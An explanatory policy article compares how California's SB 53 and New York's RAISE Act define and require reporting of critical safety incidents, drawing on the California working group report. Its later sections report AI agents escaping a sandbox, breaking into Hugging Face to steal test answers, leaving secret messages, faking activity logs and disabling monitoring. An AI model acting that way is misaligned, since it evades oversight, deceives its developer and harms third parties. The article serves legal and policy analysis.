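# Incident reporting and outside evaluation in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

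## The two laws and the report that came before them

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies that build the most powerful general-purpose AI models to publish how they manage the most severe risks and to notify a state office when something goes seriously wrong. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE (Responsible AI Safety and Education) Act on 19 December 2025, then signed a near-total rewrite of it on 27 March 2026. As of December 2026, New York's duties are due to start on 1 January 2027.

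Both laws draw on the work of a group of academics. In September 2024 Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, for advice on governing generative AI. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) on 17 June 2025. The report took no position on any bill, but it favoured a system for reporting harm from AI and legal protection for outsiders who test models.

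### Adverse events, flaws and critical safety incidents

An adverse event is a harm or malfunction, large or small, that occurs once a product is in use. The term is familiar from medicine, where doctors report bad reactions to drugs already on sale. It would be an adverse event if a chatbot told a user to take ten times the safe dose of a painkiller and the user ended up in hospital.

A flaw is a reproducible weakness in a model or the system around it, whether or not it has hurt anybody. The standard example is a jailbreak, which is wording that gets a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse.

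"Critical safety incident" is the only one of these terms defined in either statute. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds, and New York's list is the same. One example is the theft of a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds) where the theft leads to someone's death.

A single jailbreak can illustrate the difference between these terms. Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that gets a frontier model to give expert instructions for making nerve gas. That is a flaw, but it has not yet caused harm. Later, a user tries the same prompt, makes a small quantity of the gas and poisons himself. This is an adverse event but most likely not a critical safety incident, because the relevant part of the definition depends on "catastrophic risk", which in both states means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1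 billion in damage, from one incident. If a group then releases the gas in a railway station and kills 60 people, the same flaw has led to a critical safety incident, which the developer must report.

One of the four kinds of critical safety incident requires no injury, so the category covers more than very large adverse events. In this kind, a model deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke the deception, and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

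### Who the laws cover

Both states now use the same two thresholds to determine coverage, one for computing power and one for revenue. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model learns from a broad data set, produces general output and can be adapted to many tasks, as the models behind well-known chatbots can. The operations count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that additional training can therefore push a model above the threshold even if it started below it.

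A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers have heavier duties, such as publishing a full safety framework. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers roughly five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

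New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature originally passed it in June 2025, instead defined a large developer by spending, as one that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million on such training overall. The final text's switch to revenue matters most for companies with rich investors and few paying customers. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) notes that many AI developers fit that description, and that the spending test would also have covered foreign companies, including Chinese ones, that tend to have lower revenues. Under the final text, such a company is still a frontier developer if its model is big enough, but it is exempt from the duties reserved for large developers.

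The rewrite also removed distilled models from New York's definition. Distillation means using a large model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Because the smaller model may need far less computing, it can now fall outside the law even if its abilities are close to those of a model the law covers.

Only New York exempts academic research. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the act, exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. It also exempts the Empire AI consortium, a public-private research partnership. The difference from SB 53 is probably small in practice for now, since New York's legislators had paired the 10^26 figure with a computing cost of over $100 million, which few universities could pay. New York's act also covers only models that someone develops,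 deploys or operates at least partly in the state, a limit that SB 53 does not spell out.

These thresholds will become outdated as computing gets cheaper. Bommasani and colleagues urged policymakers to plan for that. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but the thresholds stay the same until the legislature amends the law. In New York, the office within the Department of Financial Services that runs the RAISE Act can propose updates in an annual report that begins in 2028.

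### From SB 1047 to the two laws

SB 1047, an earlier bill by the Californian state senator Scott Wiener, would have regulated the development of frontier models much more directly than SB 53 does. Its critics objected in particular to a "kill switch" requirement, under which developers had to be able to shut a model down, and to liability for companies that further train someone else's model. A comparison in the National Law Review suggests that the RAISE Act's sponsors left both out with those criticisms in mind. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, complaining that it singled out models by size and cost without considering where people used them. The request to Li, Cuéllar and Chayes came the same month. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, also selects models by size but requires much less of their developers.

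| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 and convenes the working group |
| January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 |
| 18 March 2025 | The working group releases its draft report |
| 12 June 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act |
| 17 June 2025 | The working group publishes its final report |
| July and September 2025 | California's legislators rewrite SB 53 |
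| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 19 December 2025 | Hochul signs the RAISE Act, on condition of later changes |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs the chapter amendment that rewrites the RAISE Act |
| 1 January 2027 | The RAISE Act takes effect |

New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, five days before the final report came out, so they could have drawn only on the draft. Bommasani and colleagues already listed New York among the states considering published safety protocols and yearly outside audits.

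California's legislators had the finished report when they rewrote SB 53, and they refer to it twice in the findings that open the law. Some of those findings repeat the working group's principles almost word for word, with a few changes. The legislature replaced "adverse event reporting systems", the term Bommasani and colleagues used for systems that make it possible to monitor AI after deployment, with "incident reporting systems". It also kept their sentence naming the key instruments of transparency, including whistleblower protections and public information sharing, but removed third-party evaluations from the list. Findings impose no duties, but these edits match the operative text, which requires reporting of critical safety incidents and not of adverse events in general.

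When New York rewrote the RAISE Act in March 2026, it adopted much of California's text, including some of the findings. Any influence the final report had on New York's law therefore came largely through California's.

### The chapter amendment

A New York governor who dislikes part of a bill can agree on changes with the leaders of both chambers and the bill's sponsors, then sign the original bill with a memo outlining those changes. In the next session, the legislature passes the changes as a separate bill, called a chapter amendment. The original bill is the law until the governor signs the amendment. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023), a guide from a group that campaigns for open government, describes the deal as a handshake with no legal force, though the group knew of no amendment that had failed. In *How the Governor Upends Bills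 Before Signing Them*, Bragg and Mellins (2024) found that Governor Hochul had amended about one in seven of the bills that reached her, twice her predecessor's rate.

The chapter amendment repealed the entire article that the RAISE Act had added to state law and replaced it with a new one. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026 and that the second chamber passed it on 11 March. The June 2025 text was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law. It became law on 19 December, so that day was 19 March 2026. On a plain reading, the old version was in force for eight days before Hochul signed its replacement, which moved the start to 2027.

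Route Fifty reports that Hochul first offered SB 53 almost verbatim. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) relays reports that she threatened to veto the bill if the sponsors refused. The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, accepted California's text as the base and won back several additions, including a shorter reporting deadline and the new office in the Department of Financial Services.

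Hochul publicly cited uniformity as her reason. In a statement reproduced in Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, she spoke of "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind. The federal government was also opposing state rules. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that a week before she signed, President Trump had issued an executive order that aimed to override state AI laws. Companies wanted uniformity too, and Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the alignment as a step away from a patchwork of state rules. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails.

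Common wording lets a developer that works in both states use one set of definitions and much of the same paperwork, and Bommasani and colleagues had themselves called harmonisation between states critical to keeping compliance costs down. The aim of uniformity accounts well for the shared thresholds and the shared definition of an incident, but less well for the loss of a rule in the June 2025 text that barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York could have kept that rule alongside California's definitions without contradiction, so industry pressure looks like the likelier explanation for its removal.

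## What the working group recommended

Bommasani and colleagues offer principles that lawmakers could put into practice in several ways, but the working group did not back a bill or draft a law. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024) had promised only a final report for the governor and the legislature to consider. In their chapter on reporting, Bommasani and colleagues do not set a deadline, name a state office to receive reports or propose penalties.

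The group's two main proposals, harm reporting and protection for outside testers, follow from an approach it calls "trust but verify." Under this approach, policymakers should use what developers disclose, because developers understand their own technology best, but other people need to be able to check those disclosures.

### Why collect reports of harm

The idea of adverse event reporting for AI predates the working group. In 2023 the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts that advises the president, recommended it as a way to monitor emerging risks. Bommasani and colleagues base their list of benefits on that recommendation and disclose in a footnote that some of them helped write it. For the design of the system they cite, among other work, a 2023 law review article by Neel Guha and colleagues, and six of its eleven authors also worked on the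 California report. Some of the group's members had been recommending adverse event reporting for two years, so the proposal did not originate in their review of the evidence for Newsom.

The first of the four benefits the working group expects is that a reporting system can reveal harms nobody predicted. Regulators define an event by its outcome, such as an injury, damaged property or lost money, so they do not have to list every way AI might cause it. Suppose a pharmacy assistant built on a frontier model confuses two drugs with similar names. No regulator would have written a rule about that mistake, but a rule about reporting injuries would still reveal it.

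Early reports can also prevent larger accidents. A company that sees the first few may fix the problem before it leads to lawsuits, and the combined data may expose a weakness that several companies' systems share. Bommasani and colleagues write that there is evidence of reporting systems preventing costly incidents and recalls, but they cite none there. They also expect standard reports to let government and industry see the same patterns and coordinate their responses. Finally, they expect reporting to cost less than other kinds of AI regulation, because a company has to report only when something goes wrong, officials can demand more documentation for serious events than for minor ones, and the agency waits for reports instead of inspecting companies.

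They add that reporting complements controlled trials and large studies but cannot replace them. In the pharmacy example, ten reports of mixed-up drugs show that the mistake happens, but nobody can tell how often without also knowing how many prescriptions the assistant handled correctly.

### Aviation, medicine and cybersecurity

The working group borrowed from three fields that have collected such reports for years. In aviation, NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots who make dangerous mistakes can describe them in confidence to NASA, which, unlike the FAA, has no power to punish them. People who report also receive limited immunity from enforcement. Bommasani and colleagues credit that immunity to NASA's system in one place and to the National Transportation Safety Board in another, but both times they conclude that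 people report more when reporting does not expose them to punishment.

The model for monitoring a product after its release comes from medicine. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) jointly run a system that collects reports of bad reactions to vaccines, and the FDA runs similar ones for drugs, with a public dashboard. The main warning also comes from medicine, where compliance can be low even when reporting is mandatory, according to a 2016 review by Bailey and colleagues that the working group cites. If doctors, who have professional duties to their patients, often fail to report, AI companies may do no better.

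Cybersecurity is the closest match for AI, because the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) takes reports of both adverse events (attacks that have happened) and flaws (weaknesses that researchers have found before anyone exploits them). CISA's web portal accepts mandatory and voluntary reports, and the agency runs several programmes that share threat information with companies. From CISA, the working group took the ideas of combining mandatory and voluntary reporting and sharing findings with industry.

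The fourth example, the AI Incidents Monitor, already deals with AI. It is run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, and uses a machine learning model to find incidents in news reports. Its weakness is that it mostly finds incidents journalists have already found. Bommasani and colleagues cite it as a system that reaches a wide audience. They warn that as such efforts multiply, someone should consolidate them before people tire of filing the same report in several places.

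### Four design choices

A government that sets up a reporting system has to decide which events people report, what information they include, who reports and who receives the reports. The challenges and principles the working group described are mostly about these four choices.

The first of three challenges that Bommasani and colleagues describe is defining which events to report. Nobody knows all the risks of frontier models, so the criteria must be broad enough to cover unforeseen risks, but criteria that are too broad make the reports hard to interpret. Some systems in other fields began with criteria so inclusive that useful reports were lost among trivial ones. Bommasani and colleagues propose starting with "a tightly defined set of harms", reviewing the reports often and widening the criteria as new risks appear. They suggest that lawmakers consider giving the agency in charge enough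 authority to widen the criteria itself. As a Californian precedent, the working group cites the state's data breach law, which legislators amended several times to cover more kinds of information as evidence of new threats came in.

This principle conflicts with the first benefit, because a system with a short list of events will miss many of the unpredicted harms it was supposed to reveal. The advice to start narrow therefore makes sense only together with the advice to revise the list regularly.

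"Narrow" could also mean very different things. The working group never defines an adverse event, and it notes that other fields define theirs by serious health outcomes, financial consequences or malfunctions. A rule covering every AI-related hospital admission would fit the recommendation, since it is narrower than one covering every complaint. A rule that starts at 50 deaths would also fit, but would produce far fewer reports.

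Officials must decide what a report contains and what format it takes. Bommasani and colleagues suggest short online forms, summaries instead of full records, and more documentation for severe events. Some systems, such as NASA's, allow confidential or anonymous reports to encourage people to come forward. Clear requirements also help the agency by giving its investigators the key facts at the start.

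**Who reports.** The working group recommends a hybrid system, in which developers must report and downstream users may. Each sees things the other misses. In the pharmacy example, the pharmacist learns that a customer has fallen ill, but only the developer can check whether the model makes the same mistake for other customers. Voluntary reports vary in reliability and take staff time to sort, and the working group says a government should weigh these drawbacks against the benefits.

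Underreporting is another of the three challenges. Bommasani and colleagues say reporting works better for risks that companies also want to reduce, and when the law offers a safe harbor or some other incentive. Reporters must also be able to notice the event, which is difficult for developers who release their models' weights, because anyone can download the model and run it where the developer cannot see it.

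The working group's weakest suggestion in this part of the report is that a developer could be exempt from mandatory reporting if it tests its model sufficiently before release and publishes a summary of the results. This would reward testing, but the group argues for reporting because even perfect safety policies cannot prevent every bad outcome. An exempt developer would no longer have to report the harms its tests had missed.

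Reports should go to agencies with authority and expertise in the area where the harm occurred. A medical regulator would receive pharmacy reports, for instance, and a financial regulator would receive reports about a model that makes bad credit decisions. The government could keep reports confidential to protect trade secrets, but Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies might also have the power to share anonymised findings with other developers who could benefit.

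The last of the working group's four principles is to use powers that regulators already have. In 2023 Newsom ordered state agencies to review their existing authority over AI, and the working group wants them to apply it to what the reports uncover. For example, a regulator that can already punish a pharmacy for dispensing the wrong drug does not need a new AI law to act when software caused the error. If a report reveals a harm that no agency can address, legislators can see which power is missing.

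The remaining challenge is institutional capacity, since all this takes staff. CISA estimated that collecting and reviewing mandatory cyber incident reports would cost billions of dollars over ten years. Bommasani and colleagues think the benefits likely far exceed that, given how much cyber incidents cost. Even so, the estimate seems at odds with their claim that reporting is cheap for government. Scope probably explains the difference, since CISA's rules cover critical infrastructure nationwide, while a state system for a handful of AI developers would receive far fewer reports. The cost would therefore be low only if the system stayed narrow. A law firm's summary, Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), identified definitions and government resources as the likely difficulties.

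### Why outsiders should test models

Outside evaluation can find problems before anyone gets hurt, whereas a reporting system finds them after release. The working group's argument for outside evaluation starts from the limits of disclosure. Developers can publish only what they know, and Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers alone cannot fully understand such a new, complex and quickly adopted technology. Developers' own staff (first parties) or hired contractors (second parties) already evaluate some prominent models. The working group also wants evaluations by third parties, who have no commercial or contractual tie to the developer.

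It gives three reasons. Thousands of people are willing to test models, far more than any company employs to do so. These outside testers are also more diverse than developers' staff, who often come from different places and backgrounds than the people AI harms most. The outside testers are therefore likely to notice problems that the staff overlook. Their independence also makes their findings easier to trust.

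These reasons do not all support the same policy. Scale and diversity are reasons to let many people test models however they choose. A single well-qualified inspector could provide independence, provided the developer did not control the inspector. This distinction became important when California's legislators used this passage to justify an audit requirement.

The working group also argues that if companies disclose their safety measures and outsiders verify them, a company that falls short will attract attention, and competition may raise standards instead of lowering them. It adds that companies that can demonstrate good practice may face less risk in court, and that states could draw on the federal institutions that already test AI instead of building all the expertise themselves.

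The group then asks for three things, the first of which is protection for researchers. Most major models are open to the public, through a paid interface or as downloadable weights, so researchers usually lack permission rather than access. Companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, and a researcher who breaks them may lose an account or face a lawsuit. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbor, an idea that some of the working group's writers had developed in earlier papers. Bommasani and colleagues endorse the idea and compare it to the protection that cybersecurity testers receive, but they leave open who would qualify and which penalties it would rule out.

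Second, researchers need rules for responsible disclosure that settle which systems they may test and how much notice a developer gets before they publish. The working group thinks that general information about a risk can usually be public, particularly if other models have already shown the same risk, but that details of a specific vulnerability should first go to the people who can fix it. The group rejects keeping flaws secret indefinitely, because experience in computer security suggests that secrecy does not keep systems safe.

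Third, findings need a way to reach every company they affect, not just the developer of the model tested. A flaw may involve companies earlier or later in the supply chain. For example, if an image model readily produces child sexual abuse imagery, the suppliers of its training data should check that data for real abuse images, and the makers of apps built on the model should check their apps. Flaws also carry over between models, and earlier research had shown that a jailbreak written for one language model can work on many others. A researcher who found a prompt that extracts instructions for nerve gas might tell one developer and leave several competitors exposed. The working group adds that the channels for passing on flaw reports could probably carry adverse event reports too, so a state could build one system for both.

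### Changes from the March draft

The March draft already contained both proposals. CalMatters (2025) quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who said the draft "seems like progress to me". He had signed an open letter, cited in the draft, in which current and former employees of AI companies called for whistleblower protections and an adverse event reporting system. According to CalMatters, the draft also suggested encouraging companies to disclose risks and vulnerabilities to developers who make their own versions of the companies' models.

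The group then received more than 60 comments, with academia, industry and civil society each contributing at least a quarter. Some pointed out that the draft never defined "adverse event", "incident" or "harm". Others raised the practical difficulties of a statewide database and the cost to those who report. On outside evaluation, commenters warned that the field was immature and lacked standards, and that evaluators struggled to get access to models.

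Bommasani and colleagues responded with changes of emphasis. They put more weight on starting with a narrow definition, so that important reports would not be lost among too many others, and added the warning about reporting fatigue and the mention of immunity in aviation. They did not supply the missing definitions. On evaluation, they clarified that their safe harbor would protect outside researchers, not AI companies. This was useful because "safe harbor" can also mean a rule that shields a company from liability if it meets certain standards, which is close to the opposite of what the group wanted. They also added the point about states using existing expertise.

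The changes on reporting all favour a smaller system, and SB 53's supporters made use of that. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote a letter for the July hearing praising the bill's "tightly defined set of critical safety incidents", which is nearly the working group's own phrase.

### How far the report shaped SB 53

The timing of SB 53's amendments is part of the evidence that the report influenced the bill. Before the summer, SB 53 dealt mainly with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. On 8 July 2025, three weeks after the final report, Wiener amended it to add published safety protocols, transparency reports and the reporting of critical safety incidents. A week later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection issued *SB 53* (2025), an analysis that describes the bill as an attempt to implement the working group's recommendations.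 The committee quotes the passage on hybrid reporting and writes that the bill "strongly incorporates" it, since the bill required developers to report incidents to the Attorney General and allowed members of the public to do so. The committee also quotes the report to support two amendments of its own, an annual anonymised summary of incidents and, from 2030, an annual audit.

Such statements are weaker evidence than they look. Wiener and the bill's sponsors needed the signature of the governor who had vetoed SB 1047 and commissioned the report, so they had good reason to present the bill as based on the report whether or not it was. That motive does not as easily explain detailed matches between the two texts. Bommasani and colleagues recommend judging a threshold by how early a developer can know whether it applies, how easily someone can measure it and whether outsiders can verify it.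 The July text told the Attorney General to consider almost exactly those three points when updating the definition of a large developer. Bommasani and colleagues also ask for clarity about how much access outside evaluators had before a model's release, whether they were independent and what they were allowed to disclose. The July text required developers to publish all three. The drafters are very unlikely to have come up with these lists independently within weeks of the report.

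The main requirements, however, predate the working group's report. In 2024, before the working group existed, SB 1047 included requirements that developers report safety incidents to the state and hire outside auditors. New York's legislators had also passed incident reporting and audit requirements before the final report came out. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the two states' bills defined critical incidents in similar ways. That definition cannot have come from the report, which does not define the term. The deadlines did not come from the report either. The committee added a 24-hour deadline for imminent dangers after comparing SB 53's 15 days with New York's 72 hours.

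The working group's report, by Bommasani and colleagues, criticises the use of computing power as the sole threshold. The committee cited that criticism when it added a revenue test of $100 million, a figure Anthropic had mentioned in its own proposal for transparency rules. But the report also cautions against ordinary measures of company size, because small companies can build influential and risky models. It allows that a revenue threshold may suit a law meant to protect start-ups, so the committee's choice is defensible, though it did not follow from the passage the committee quoted.

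Opponents also relied on the report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups complained that the bill diverged from the working group's findings. They objected, for example, that a developer might have to report incidents in systems that other companies modified and controlled, although the working group had recognised that companies along the supply chain have different roles.

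The report probably made it politically possible to bring back parts of SB 1047 in a milder form, and supplied some of the details. The edits to the bill's opening findings fit this reading. The change from "adverse event" to "incident" came after July and means little by itself, since the working group treats the two as different industries' names for the same kind of system. Third-party evaluations were already missing from the findings in July, which matches the bill's lack of a safe harbor for outside researchers.

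The committee's audit did not fill that gap. The committee justified the audit by quoting the working group's whole passage on scale, diversity and independence, including the thousands of people willing to test models. But the amendment required each large developer to choose and hire one auditor a year, who would check whether the company had followed its own safety protocol. Such an auditor might be independent in judgement, but lacks the numbers and variety of the volunteers the working group described, and is closer to what the group calls a second party.

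## Which events count as reportable

A developer has to report an event to California only if it is a critical safety incident, so the definition of that term largely determines what the state learns. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which count only if actual harm has occurred. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that a similar Illinois law, SB 315, uses the same definition as California and New York.

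### The four kinds of incident

When someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights without permission, the developer must report it only if this "results in death or bodily injury". A single injured person is enough, and the injury need not be serious. Tracing the injury back to the theft is difficult. Suppose a criminal group copies a model's weights, strips out the safety training and uses the model to plan an arson attack that burns a security guard. The developer may discover the theft within hours, but it cannot see what happens on the group's computers and may never learn that its model was involved in the fire.

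Another kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The harm has to come from a single incident and pass the threshold given earlier (50 victims or $1 billion). The model must also have contributed in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
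- by evading the control of its developer or user.

If 60 people died after a model gave each of them dangerous medical advice in separate conversations, the deaths would exceed the threshold of 50 but would not come from a single incident, and bad medical advice is not on the list. SB 53 also excludes risks from information that was already publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model.

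A loss of control over a frontier model is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury. One injury is enough, but property damage does not count. If an escaped model destroyed $900 million worth of data and hurt nobody, the incident would not be reportable as a loss of control, and it would also fall short of the $1 billion needed for a catastrophe. SB 53 does not define "loss of control", so if an AI agent (software that uses a model and other tools to carry out tasks with little human direction) does not stop when told to, the developer has to decide whether the agent has escaped its control or merely malfunctioned.

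Deception is the only kind of reportable incident that requires no harm, but it must meet three conditions. The model must use deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do this outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deceiving a customer therefore doesn't count, nor does lying to the developer for a purpose other than avoiding oversight. The risk condition is the vaguest, because SB 53 sets no baseline for measuring the increase and no test for what is material.

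SB 53's definition of a reportable incident only partly matches the legislature's stated reason for reporting. The legislature wrote in the bill's opening findings that timely reports let the government respond if advanced capabilities emerge that "may pose a threat to the public". That is a reason to collect reports before anyone gets hurt, but only the definition's deception provision covers events that have not yet hurt anyone.

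### How the definition became narrower

SB 1047 defined an "artificial intelligence safety incident" as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", so an incident could count even if no harm occurred. Critical harm meant disasters on the scale of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The increase in risk could come from a model acting on its own without a user's request, from the theft, leak or escape of its weights, from a critical failure of the developer's controls, or from unauthorised use of the model to cause critical harm.

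The June 2025 RAISE text has almost the same list. Critical harm itself was reportable, and so were four kinds of event that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

- a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user";
- "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a model's weights;
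- the "critical failure of any technical or administrative controls";
- the "unauthorized use of a frontier model".

The final RAISE Act replaces these phrases with California's. A theft is now reportable only if it injures someone, and a failure of controls is reportable only if it is a loss of control that injures someone or if it involves the model deceiving its developer. In the June 2025 RAISE text, evidence of increased risk was enough to make any of the four kinds of event reportable. In the final Act, it is enough only for deception, and the increase has to be material.

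The rewrite widened New York's definition in one respect. The June 2025 RAISE text set the casualty threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, whereas the final RAISE Act sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50.

California's legislators made the same two changes to SB 53 while it was in the Assembly. In July 2025 the Assembly's privacy committee described catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. By September the death threshold had fallen to 50. An Assembly committee analysis from that month also lists an amendment narrowing some incident categories "to those that actually result in harm". These must be weight theft and loss of control, because harm from a materialised catastrophe already involves harm and the deception category still doesn't require any.

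The lower death threshold expanded the set of reportable events, but the harm requirement probably narrowed it by more. The lower threshold matters only if a single incident kills or seriously injures between 51 and 100 people. The harm requirement excludes every theft and every escape in which nobody gets hurt, and such events are likely to be far more common than disasters of that size. The September amendments also excluded losses in equity value, so a collapse in a company's share price does not count toward the $1 billion in damage.

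Industry opposition probably led to the narrowing. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Newsom signed SB 53 only after its supporters had softened it to overcome that opposition. Wiener told KQED that he had worked hard with the governor to produce a meaningful bill "that he would sign".

### Five cases under both laws

The table applies the definitions to five events. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act share a column because their definitions are the same. The entries "possibly" and "probably" in the last column apply only if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, which the June 2025 RAISE text required.

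| Event | SB 53 and final RAISE Act | June 2025 RAISE text |
|---|---|---|
| A universal jailbreak with no known victim | Not reportable | Possibly reportable, as a critical failure of controls |
| Stolen weights, with no injury | Not reportable unless an injury follows | Probably reportable, as theft |
| A chatbot linked to one suicide | Almost certainly not reportable | Almost certainly not reportable |
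| A model deceives its developer during ordinary internal use | Reportable if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably reportable, as autonomous behaviour |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face during an evaluation | Not reportable, according to Cal OES, though the deception provision arguably applies | Probably reportable, as autonomous behaviour and a critical failure of controls |

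A universal jailbreak gets a model to comply with almost any forbidden request, but it does not meet the definition of a reportable incident if nobody has been harmed. The deception provision does not cover it either, because that provision applies when a model deceives its developer, and in a jailbreak the user deceives the model. The same definition applies to outsiders who report a jailbreak through the state's public channel.

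The drawback of the harm requirement is clearest when weights are stolen, because SB 53 does not require the developer to report the theft until it leads to an injury. Whoever has the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer cannot get it back. An early report would give the state time to warn likely targets. Other provisions of SB 53 treat such theft as a serious danger by requiring large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights.

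The suicide is the hardest of the five to classify, because a single death is reportable if it results from a loss of control. It seems strained to say that a chatbot has escaped its developer's control when it acts against its training and encourages a user to die. The chatbot is still replying to a user inside a product its developer operates, and the findings in SB 53 mention loss of control alongside hacking and biological attacks. In practice, courts are dealing with such harms. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that at least eight states have sued OpenAI, claiming among other things that ChatGPT coached people to kill themselves.

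Deception during internal use is the case SB 53 handles best. The report form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use of a model, so the legislature clearly had such events in mind. The Associated Press describes a possible real example. According to a lawsuit by California's Attorney General, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This happened in internal deployment, not in a test designed to provoke it, and it plainly concerned the developer's monitoring. It is debatable whether disabling a monitor is a "deceptive technique" and whether these agents demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public cannot check whether OpenAI filed one.

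### The Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first prominent test of the definition. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data sets, disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said the attack had come from its own models. The company had been testing the hacking ability of two models, one still unreleased, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. They exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get out, then broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part and gained access to five customer data sets.

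Nobody was injured, which rules out the provisions on weight theft and loss of control. The breach resembles a catastrophic risk in kind, since SB 53 lists unsupervised cyberattacks, but it caused far less than $1 billion in damage. That leaves the provision on deception, and Arnold and Llerena examine its conditions one at a time.

Arnold and Llerena find it arguable that the agents deceived OpenAI. The agents bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but they may have just been using every available means to complete the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Later evidence makes deception more likely. Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with OpenAI's permission and found that the agents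 had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs.

California's law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking, so KQED overstates the exclusion when it writes that the law "expressly excludes" this kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena also conclude that the breach arguably happened outside an excluded test, because nothing suggests that OpenAI planned for an attack on a real company.

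They consider the condition about catastrophic risk the hardest to satisfy. Most improvements in a model's abilities raise the potential for harm to some extent, they argue, and an incident with little financial damage and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. The first part of this argument is stronger than the second, because the condition concerns what an incident demonstrates about risk, and an incident that did little damage can still demonstrate a catastrophic risk. A model that has just carried out an unsupervised attack on another company provides fairly direct evidence about the risk of a larger one. OpenAI could have made a reasonable case either for reporting the breach or for having no duty to report it.

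California's officials took the narrower view. At a hearing of the Assembly's privacy committee on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the homeland security division at Cal OES, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". It is unclear from Snow's remark which condition the breach failed to meet, but it was most likely catastrophic risk. His reading does not bind a court, and the Attorney General enforces SB 53.

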